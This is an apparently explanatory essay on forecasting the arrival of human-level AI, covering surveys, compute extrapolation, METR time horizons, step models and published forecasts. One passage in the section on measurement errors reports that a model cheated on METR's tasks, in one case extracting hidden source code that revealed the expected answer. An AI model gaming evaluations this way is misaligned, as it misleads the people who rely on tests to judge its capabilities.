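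Experienced researchers may give longer estimates than newcomers because most of the progress was recent. Suppose the completed share of a task doubles every five years and has now reached 16%. It was 8% five years ago and 1% twenty years ago. A newcomer who has watched it rise by 8 points in five years expects the remaining 84 points to take 53 years. A veteran who has watched it rise by 15 points in twenty years expects them to take 112 years. If the doubling continues, the task will be complete in 13 years, far sooner than either expects.

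In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating. AI Impacts notes that newcomers may instead overrate the advances they have seen. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the acceleration was temporary, the veterans' slower average is the better guide.

The two surveys also covered different subjects. Machine-learning researchers did not report on analogical reasoning or knowledge representation, which may matter for human-level AI. Hanson thought human-level AI would require most subfields, not just half, to reach human level, so it would take longer than the median.

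Answers about machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for reaching human level than answers about narrower subfields, which is inconsistent because the whole field can't reach human level before its parts do. The counts for these two groups also add up to 139 responses, but AI Impacts used only 107, so either some responses are in both groups or one of the counts is wrong. Respondents probably did not think hard about their percentages. When the survey asked directly for the date by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, the median answer was also 2056, but this may only mean that people gave the same hunch in two forms.

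### What constant speed would require

Critics of Hanson's extrapolation ask what would have to keep growing for progress to continue at the same speed. The computation available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before his survey. Another 372 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 1000^(372/20), or about 10^56.

A more careful version assumes that the world economy grows by 3.5% a year and that the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years. Computation then grows by a factor of about 10^53 by 2392. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations to train, so the largest training run of 2392 would use 10^76. Ordinary computers could not have performed that many operations with the energy from all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation. Davidson uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate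 of 10^41 operations for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history.

The same objection applies to researchers. At the 11% yearly growth that Davidson took from AI papers, research effort would increase by a factor of about 10^17 in 372 years, more than any possible population could supply.

So the inputs can't keep growing as they did, but this alone is no reason to expect human-level AI sooner. If each further 5% of the task requires another thousandfold increase in computation, progress will slow when computation stops growing, and Hanson's estimate of centuries will be too short. The reason to expect an earlier date is the comparison with evolution. If 10^41 operations were enough to produce human intelligence, the task can't require 10^76, so later increases in computation must achieve more than earlier ones. At the rates above, the largest training run would pass 10^41 operations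 about 125 years after 2020, even if companies never spent a larger share of the world's income on it.

The evolution of the human brain suggests that most of the progress towards human-level AI could come near the end. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution took to produce us, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. Yet few researchers would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 99% of the way to human level.

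A defender of Hanson can argue that AI researchers don't lack computation, because nobody would know what to run on an unlimited computer. The evolutionary figure also counts only nervous systems, not the environment in which they evolved. These are reasonable doubts about the exact number, but they would have to account for a gap of 35 orders of magnitude.

The shorter estimates from the 2016 survey imply less computation. The most experienced group's estimate of 142 years implies about 10^43 operations, still more than evolution's figure, while the whole sample's estimate of 36 years implies only about 10^28. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, developers will reach that level around 2028 instead of 2056. This comparison is rough, because the respondents had already seen spending on computation rise quickly and may have assumed that it would continue.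 But if progress depends more on inputs than on elapsed time, an extrapolation in calendar time can be wrong by decades in either direction.

### A score out of 100

Test results can replace researchers' guesses about the share already done. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from a century of tests on people. Each ability counts for 10 points, and AGI requires all 100.

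GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. The last column of the table assumes that each ability keeps improving at its average speed between the two releases.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
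| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 2027 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 2029 |

The total rose by 30 points in 2.4 years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years and AGI would arrive in early 2029. But three of the individual abilities did not improve at all, and if they never do, the total will stop at 77. Extrapolating the total ignores this limit, because it amounts to letting further gains in mathematics, where there are no points left to gain, make up for a lack of memory.

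Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a serious weakness. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A system could score 90% overall and still forget everything between conversations. Developers compensate by feeding the system very long texts each time, which is expensive and works poorly for tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

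*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with geometric means, which fall sharply if any component is low. GPT-4 got full marks in four parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6.3%. This penalty is partly arbitrary, because a strict geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. The 6.3% comes from counting the zero as 0.0001%, and counting it as 1% would give 40%. The geometric mean correctly reflects that a missing ability matters, but it doesn't measure how far away that ability is.

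*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, says this approach uses well-tested measures and a precise standard, the well-educated adult. It objects that the definition doesn't make clear whether a system passes if it can do each task only when someone prompts it. The tests also don't measure cost or the specialised knowledge that occupations require. An AI could therefore score 100% without being cheap or skilled enough to count as human-level AI.

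### Time horizons as a measure of distance

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks. These horizons have no fixed maximum, so a forecaster has to choose which horizon would count as human-level AI. In the January 2026 version, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes (METR, 2026).

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more.

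Suppose the goal is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. A system with a 16-hour horizon is 0.8% of the way there in hours. Measured in doublings from a starting horizon of 3.5 minutes, it is 54% of the way there, having completed 8.1 of the 15.1 doublings needed.

May 2026 is a little over three years after GPT-4's release. At constant speed, the formula gives about 390 more years for a share of 0.8%, close to the figure from Hanson's respondents, and 2.7 more years for a share of 54%.

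Doublings are the better unit for predicting the horizon itself, because METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. This doesn't mean that each doubling completes an equal part of the work needed for human-level AI. The 54% also depends on where the count begins. Starting at one second instead of 3.5 minutes would raise it to 69%. The number of doublings left determines the date, and it is about seven in both cases.

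The next table starts from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026. The longest doubling time, seven months, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure and used data from 2019 onwards. The shortest, 89 days, is METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months.

| Finish line | Doublings left | Every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
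|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a month's work) | 3.3 | February 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.0 | January 2028 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 10.3 | November 2028 | October 2029 | May 2032 |
| 80,000 hours (a career) | 12.3 | May 2029 | June 2030 | July 2033 |

If horizons double every four months, setting the threshold at career-long tasks instead of month-long ones, which are 500 times shorter, delays the date by three years. The dates in the whole table span less than seven years. Someone who accepts that human-level AI is a matter of longer horizons, and that horizons will keep doubling, must therefore expect an early date almost regardless of the details. The serious disagreements are about those two assumptions.

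*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Measured in doublings, a 40-hour horizon is 63% of the way from GPT-4's horizon to 2,000 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the remaining 5.6 doublings would take until mid-2028, slightly earlier than the table's figure for a doubling time of four months.

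### Errors in the measurement and changes of speed

Individual measurements are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. In June, METR (2026) explained that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how one treats cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

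The forum post *how to game the metr plot* complained that there were only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizons by training on similar material, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that six years of earlier models and other sets of tasks also support the exponential trend.

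Such errors have a fairly small effect on the estimated date. If horizons double every four months, lowering a horizon by 30% adds about half a doubling to the distance left, or about two months, and lowering it by 60% adds about five months. The errors would matter more if they grew from model to model, because they would then distort the estimated doubling time as well.

A change in the doubling time has a larger effect. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. If each later one takes 10% more time than the one before, they take 38 months. Slower growth in computation would lengthen the doubling time, and AI systems that help with research could shorten it.

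There is some evidence of such help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. It judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

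### The receding finish line

Steve Newman argued in 2023, in *The AI Progress Paradox*, that people discover the full size of some problems only by solving parts of them. Engineers couldn't learn how self-driving cars would handle emergency crews until the cars could stay in their lanes and drive long distances. Cancer researchers developed drugs that worked for some patients and then found that cancer was many different diseases. People assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess, until programs played it well by searching through moves.

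Newman thought the finish line for human-level AI was receding almost as fast as researchers approached it. To include this in the calculation, suppose that for each doubling of the time horizon, researchers discover that they need another half a doubling. Seven remaining doublings then become 14, which take nearly five years at four months each. If they discover that they need another nine tenths of a doubling each time, the seven become 70 and take about 23 years. If they need a whole extra doubling each time, seven always remain and they never reach human-level AI.

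A forecaster can fix the finish line in advance, as Hanson did for his subfields and Hendrycks and colleagues did with their tests. But a fixed test may omit something that human-level AI requires, as chess did. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, is a recent example. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software that OpenAI had adapted to the model, and 62.7% with the standard software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say AGI was created with this model. The test's organisers replied that closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, so even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

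Part of Newman's argument is now out of date. He observed that AI's successes in 2023 were on tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, in a single pass and without knowing the background. AI systems now complete many of the longer tasks in METR's suite, which require repeated attempts and corrections. These tasks still require little knowledge of the background, because METR designs them to be self-contained. Self-driving cars have also begun to carry paying passengers in several American cities, which suggests that a finish line can eventually stop receding, even after years.

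### Benchmarks and real work

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows a project works faster. Its tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Closing that gap would take 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a weak field may be a few years behind. Human-level AI arrives only when the last important field catches up, so a forecast based on software alone leaves out that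 delay.

Some fields have hardly any measured progress to extrapolate. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents on realistic tasks in 11 fields, allowing up to eight hours per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the best agent completed 12% of the tasks and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, though the report mentions them only for cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment.

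METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on code or mathematics by rewarding correct answers over repeated attempts, but this is much harder when nobody can check the answers quickly. If human-level AI depends on such judgement, more doublings on checkable tasks may not bring it closer.

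In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. He estimated that AI had an 80% success rate on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A gap of that size is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months if task length doubled every four months for real work, as it does on benchmarks. Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly than that, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

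OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task they could complete about 30% of the time at least doubled in seven months. Success rates also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's finding and OpenAI's may both be correct, because success rates near 30% can rise quickly while the tasks that agents complete reliably remain short. Human-level AI would need the reliability that Naam measured, and by that standard agents have further to go and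 are improving more slowly.

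## How knowledge of progress changes the yearly chance

If human-level AI has a constant 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 200 years. Steady progress that completes a tenth of the task every 20 years also takes 200 years. But the constant chance gives a 4.9% probability of human-level AI in the first decade, while steady progress gives almost none. After 190 years without human-level AI, the constant chance still gives 4.9% for the next decade, while someone who has seen 95% of the task completed expects the rest to be finished by the end of that decade.

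These forecasts differ so much because only one forecaster knows how far the work has progressed. Most people who forecast human-level AI know something about this, but not much.

### A model with ten steps

In a step model, researchers must complete several steps one after another. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a constant hazard and an average length of 20 years.

The number of steps researchers would complete in *T* years then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *T*/20, the standard distribution for events that occur at random at a steady rate. If *k* steps remain, human-level AI arrives within *T* years if researchers complete at least *k* steps in that time. Writing *x* for *T*/20,

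P(within *T* years) = 1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

For a decade, *x* is 0.5. With one step left, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

| Steps left | Average wait | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 40 years | 9.0% | 71% | 96% |
| 3 | 60 years | 1.4% | 46% | 88% |
| 5 | 100 years | 0.02% | 11% | 56% |
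| 8 | 160 years | 6 in 100 million | 0.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 200 years | 2 in 10 billion | 0.03% | 3% |

As the number of remaining steps grows, the average wait rises in proportion, but the chance for the next decade falls much faster. Going from one step to two divides that chance by about four, and going from four to five divides it by about ten. Someone planning for the next ten years should therefore ignore a fixed chance of 1 in 200 if they know that eight steps remain, because it is too high, or that only one remains, because it is far too low.

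### When the number of steps left is unknown

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to one step remaining and 90% to five or more. Her chance for the next decade is 10% of 39%, plus at most 90% of 0.02%, which is about 4%. That is close to the 4.9% from the constant hazard, even though she thinks human-level AI is probably a century or more away.

Nearly all of her 4% comes from the one-step case, which she considers unlikely. Human-level AI is about 2,300 times as likely to arrive within the decade with one step left as with five, so the five-step case would add as much to her forecast only if she thought it 2,300 times as probable. She therefore gains little by working out whether the distant case involves five steps or fifty. She should focus on whether the 10% chance she gives the one-step case ought to be 2% or 30%, which would change her forecast to 0.8% or 12%.

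How long each step takes matters less. If each took 10 years on average instead of 20, her forecast would rise from 4% to at most 6.7%.

Her forecast for later decades first falls and then rises. If the distant case is exactly five steps and the first decade passes without human-level AI, she becomes more doubtful that only one step remained, and her chance for the second decade is 2.8%. It rises to 4.4% by the fourth decade, because researchers may have completed most of the five steps by then.

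A forecaster with no idea how many of the ten steps remain might give each number from one to ten the same probability. She then gets a 5.0% chance of human-level AI in the next decade, almost exactly what the constant hazard gives. To see why, imagine runners spread evenly along a ten-lap race. If each runs half a lap in the next minute, one in twenty of them crosses the finishing line. A fixed yearly chance is therefore a reasonable short-term forecast of steady progress for someone who doesn't know how many steps remain.

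The two forecasts differ more over longer periods. The forecaster who spreads her probability over ten steps gives a 25% chance within 50 years and a 50% chance within 100 years, while the constant hazard gives 22% and 39%. Her figures are higher because she believes that no more than ten steps remain.

### Davidson's comparison

Davidson tested his model against models with several parts. In one version, AGI requires several independent achievements that researchers can complete in any order, such as human-level vision and human-level planning. He keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25% however many parts the model has, so that only the timing differs.

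In a model with two parts, each part needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without AGI, there is a 56% chance that one part remained and a 44% chance that both did. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 8.9% with one part left and 0.8% with two, so the weighted average is 5.4%. As in the ten-step example, nearly all of this probability comes from the case closest to completion, here the one with a single part left. Davidson gets 4.2% with one part in total and 6.9% with 100.

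In a simulation where AGI required ten steps in order, the yearly chance of AGI overtook that of the single-part model after about 50 years. The two chances then stayed within a factor of about two of each other.

This agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps researchers have completed, since only one may remain. If she learns that several independent parts remain, her forecast falls sharply. Davidson illustrates this by applying Laplace's rule to each part, even though the rule is optimistic.

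| Independent parts known to remain in 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

These figures would be the same if there had been 1,000 parts and researchers had already completed 997. The model treats the parts as independent, so completing 997 is no reason to expect the last three to be easy. Davidson uses this example to show how strong the assumption of independence is. In practice, a method that solved hundreds of problems would probably help with the next few.

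The comparison also depends on keeping the 100-year chance the same. Suppose a forecaster knows that ten steps remained in 1956, each taking 20 years on average, but doesn't know how many are now complete. This model gives only a 3% chance of success in the first 100 years. At the end of 2026, its chance for the following year is about 1 in 3,000, far below 1 in 200, because ten such steps are very unlikely to be finished in 70 years. So a step model with unknown progress matches a constant chance only if the forecaster also thinks that success within a century was realistic at the outset.

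Davidson describes a more extreme version of this view, in which AGI has so many independent parts that the chance of completing them all in the first century was negligible. He thinks it is reasonable to give this version some weight but not to be confident in it, because other fields have achieved ambitious goals quickly.

### Ruling out the next few years

A forecaster may know too little to count the steps but still be able to see that human-level AI won't arrive next year. Davidson leaves such knowledge out of his model but suggests a simple way to add it, by treating the years the forecaster rules out as failures that have already happened. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

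Losing five of the 16 years would by itself lower the probability only from 8.0% to about 5.5%. The rest of the fall comes from a lower yearly chance. It is larger than in a model that counts calendar years, where five more years without success hardly change the yearly chance.

The same adjustment works for any date. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per calendar year, someone who in 2021 ruled out AGI before the end of 2028 would have lowered her probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.1%, and her probability of AGI by 2100 from 18% to 16%. Knowing that human-level AI is not imminent therefore lowers a short forecast proportionally more than a long one.

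How many years a forecaster can rule out is a matter of judgement. Davidson says it depends on how large the gap between current systems and AGI is, how fast it is closing, how steady that speed will be, and how confident the forecaster is in these estimates. Confidence is the hardest of these to justify. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that she has misjudged the gap should give the years she wanted to rule out a tenth of the probability they would otherwise have, instead of none.

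### An argument about steps behind and steps ahead

In January 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do the most good they can, discussed what past AI progress shows about how much remains. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, had argued that nobody can be confident that artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, is more than a decade away. He thought a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Superintelligence is a more demanding goal than human-level AI, though the participants often moved between the two.

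A commenter who works as an AI researcher replied that the chance of any single decade producing superintelligence is "way less than 1%". He saw little evidence to change this, because current language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning it.

Chappell answered that the chance of superintelligence varies by decade. It is disproportionately high when recent progress has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think that more such progress could soon produce superintelligence, and disproportionately low before any such signs appear or centuries after them.

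The commenter then argued that having taken many steps doesn't mean that few remain. Neural networks and the methods for training them are old, he said, and the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models. He also pointed to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what it might do. The first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came a century later, although computing had seemed to be advancing quickly in Lovelace's time too.

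The step model supports his point about steps behind and ahead. If nobody knows how many steps there are in total, completing six of them shows roughly how long a step takes but not how many remain. But the model doesn't justify his estimate. With 20-year steps, the chance of human-level AI in the decade is below 1% only if the probability that just one step remains is below 2.5%, and below 0.1% only if that probability is below 0.25%. Past steps can't justify that much confidence that more than one step remains if they give no information about how many are left.

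His low estimate depends on his other claim, that current methods are irrelevant to superintelligence and something entirely different is needed. That claim would justify a low number if he could be nearly certain of it. Suppose he is 95% sure, and gives superintelligence a 0.1% chance this decade if he is right and a 20% chance if he is wrong. His overall chance is then 1.1%, which is above the level he dismissed.

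Chappell is right about the direction of the change, but the argument does little to establish its size. Take the forecaster who gives equal probability to each number of remaining steps from one to ten. If researchers complete a step and superintelligence doesn't arrive, nine equally likely cases remain, and her estimate of the chance of superintelligence in the next decade rises only from 5.0% to 5.6%. Surprising progress has a larger effect if it also shows that steps are quicker than she thought. If she concludes that a step takes ten years instead of 20, her estimate rises to 11%.

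Chappell also found it incredible to deny that the present would rank among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computer science before superintelligence. If superintelligence were sure to come in one of those 100 periods and equally likely in each, the present one would have a 1% chance. But the ranking doesn't establish either condition. In a step model, the early steps may be as impressive as the late ones, yet only the last brings superintelligence. Chappell accepted that Lovelace's contemporaries could have thought their time unusually promising and still been about 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

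Another participant, David Mathers, started from a base rate. A 25% chance of AGI arriving in the next hundred years, divided evenly, gives 2.5% per decade. To be cautious, he then cut the figure for the next decade fivefold to 0.5%, or about 1 in 2,000 a year. He considered even that worth worrying about, and his own estimate was more than 1%.

In the step model, with 20-year steps, Mathers's cut is equivalent to lowering the probability that one step remains from about 6% to 1.3%. Making such a correction explicit is sensible because others can then dispute its size. But both of his inputs are guesses, and he admitted that 25% might be far too high. If he keeps the 25% for the century, he must move the probability he removed to later decades, so that those decades average 2.7% each.

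Mathers conceded that he had no evidence against AGI being more than 20 jumps away, each as large as the recent ones. This weakens his argument less than it seems to. Suppose a jump takes five years on average. Suppose also that he gives a 50% probability to more than 20 jumps remaining and spreads the other 50% evenly over one to 20. Researchers would then complete an average of two jumps in ten years, and the chance of AGI within that time would be 5%. For that chance to fall to 0.5%, he would have to be 95% sure that more than 20 jumps remain.

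### Multiplying the chances of all the steps

Some forecasters try to list everything that must happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Those tasks include physical work, so this is a higher bar than human-level AI. They estimated the probability that each event would happen by 2043, assuming the earlier ones in the list had happened.

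| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
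| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All of these | 0.4% |

A 0.4% chance over the twenty or so years from 2023 averages about 1 in 5,000 a year. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% has to defend ten probabilities that average about 79%, whereas these average 58% (both are geometric means, because the probabilities are multiplied). Leaving out the robots, which human-level AI doesn't need, raises the total only to 0.7%. Also assuming that no derailment happens raises it to 1.8%.

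Critics objected that the events are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities gives far too low a result. Companies that produce vast numbers of chips will also make AI cheaper to run, and one technical breakthrough may help with several steps. If ten steps are independent and each has a 58% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.4%. Now suppose the whole problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance for each step, or hard, with a 26% chance for each. Each step still has a 58% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is 17%, about 40 times as high.

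Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional probabilities because they expected this objection. They assumed, for instance, that a world already on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. Their multiplication is therefore valid, but it is hard to make the conditional estimates large enough. In the example, the chance of the second step should rise from 58% to 76% once the first has succeeded, and the chance of the third should rise to 85% once both have, because each success is evidence that the problem is easy. Someone who estimates ten steps in order can easily make the early adjustments and forget the later ones, and we can't tell from the final numbers whether this happened.

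Another objection is that a list of necessary steps leaves out other ways to succeed. If the algorithms are very efficient, fewer chips will be needed. AI systems that could do research but not physical work might design the missing robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages. The first chance is 1 in 2, but the second is only 1 in 32.

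The two forecasters replied that they had kept the steps general enough to cover many routes, and that their estimate for cost already allowed for algorithms more efficient than the brain. The critic accepted the point about cost but still didn't see what the other figures represented. Alternative routes can greatly increase the total, which would rise from 0.4% to 7% if each of the five technical steps had a backup with an independent 50% chance of working.

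Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good way to catch an optimistic forecast that omits a requirement. It is much less reliable as proof that the chance is below 1%, because the result depends on every listed step being necessary and on ten conditional estimates, several of which concern events without close precedents. The unlikely case that the problem is easy matters here, as it does in the simpler step model. If there is a 5% chance that the problem is easy enough for each of the ten steps to have a 90% probability, that case alone contributes 1.7%, four times the published total.

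### When evidence of progress should count

In all these disputes, the forecaster needs to know how much a piece of news should change the probability that few steps remain. News should raise that probability only if it was more likely to appear with the end near than with the end far off. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the end is near are multiplied by the ratio of these two likelihoods:

new odds = old odds × P(news if the end is near) / P(news if the end is far)

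The next table starts with a 10% probability that one step remains and 90% that five do, which is odds of 1 to 9.

| How much likelier the news is if the end is near | Probability that one step remains | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5% | 2.1% |
| Equally likely | 10% | 4.0% |
| 3 times as likely | 25% | 9.8% |
| 10 times as likely | 53% | 21% |

Rapid progress is consistent with human-level AI being near, but also with it being far away, because young fields often advance quickly when their goals are still distant, as Babbage's did. People often make the mistake of considering only the first possibility. If rapid progress would be just as likely with five steps left as with one, it doesn't change the estimate of how many steps remain, though it may still shorten the estimate of how long each step takes.

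The participants in Chappell's discussion disagreed about whether AI companies' statements and funding are evidence that AGI is near. Mathers took both as some evidence. The commenter replied that companies will say AGI is close whatever they believe, because their funding or share price depends on it. If he is right, the ratio for their statements is about 1, and a forecaster should ignore them. Mathers answered that investors have money at stake and would be unlikely to pay for a 1-in-1,000 chance. This is a better argument, because the risk of losing money gives investors a reason to judge correctly whether AGI is near. But investors can also profit from useful products that fall well short of AGI, and the commenter said that many investors he had met didn't understand the technology. A ratio of 2 would raise the chance for the decade from 4.0% to 7.2%.

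When two forecasters both think AGI is unlikely, its absence does little to show which of them is right. Another participant pointed out that a decade without AGI wouldn't show whether 2% or 1 in 50,000 had been the right forecast. The forecaster who said 2% gave such a decade a 98% probability, and the one who said 1 in 50,000 gave it almost 100%, so the odds between them barely change. They would have to look for earlier signs on which their views differ more.

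Suppose AI systems double the length of the software tasks they can complete. One forecaster thinks that reliability on long projects is the only missing step to human-level AI. Another thinks that AI will master every task with a checkable answer but still lack the judgement to choose which problems to work on. Both should have expected the doubling, so however impressive it is, it does little to show which of them is right. The second forecaster would have much more trouble explaining AI systems that repeatedly chose, without help, research questions that experts found worthwhile.

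## How the estimates compare with other forecasts and with events

Published forecasts of human-level AI usually give probabilities for two or three dates instead of a chance per year, so comparing them with 1 in 200 requires working out the average yearly chance between those dates. That average is well above 1 in 200 for most recent forecasts, though the gap depends heavily on the milestone being forecast.

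### Converting the forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts exchanged arguments and revised their predictions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI: 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

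These figures imply a 99% chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 and a 79.5% chance of none by the end of 2050. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance of another 20 years without it is therefore 79.5/99, or 80.3%. The twentieth root of 0.803 is 0.989, so the average chance of AGI between 2030 and 2050 is 1.1% a year. The same calculation gives 2.3% a year from 2050 to 2100 and 0.12% a year, about 1 in 800, from the tournament to 2030.

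In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a harder question: how likely is it that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists? AGI here means an AI on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

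Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. That averages 2.0% a year until 2050 and 2.2% a year for the rest of the century. But this calculation combines two separate medians, which may come from different panellists, so possibly nobody on the panel holds the combined forecast. The nearly constant average also doesn't show that any panellist believes in a constant hazard, because combining the forecasts of people who expect AGI in different decades can produce a steady rate.

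Other forecasts use other milestones:

- Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 in January 2023. Its AGI must pass a hostile Turing test, in which it has to seem as human as someone in the top 5% of people who can consult experts.
- AI Impacts surveyed researchers in autumn 2023. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.
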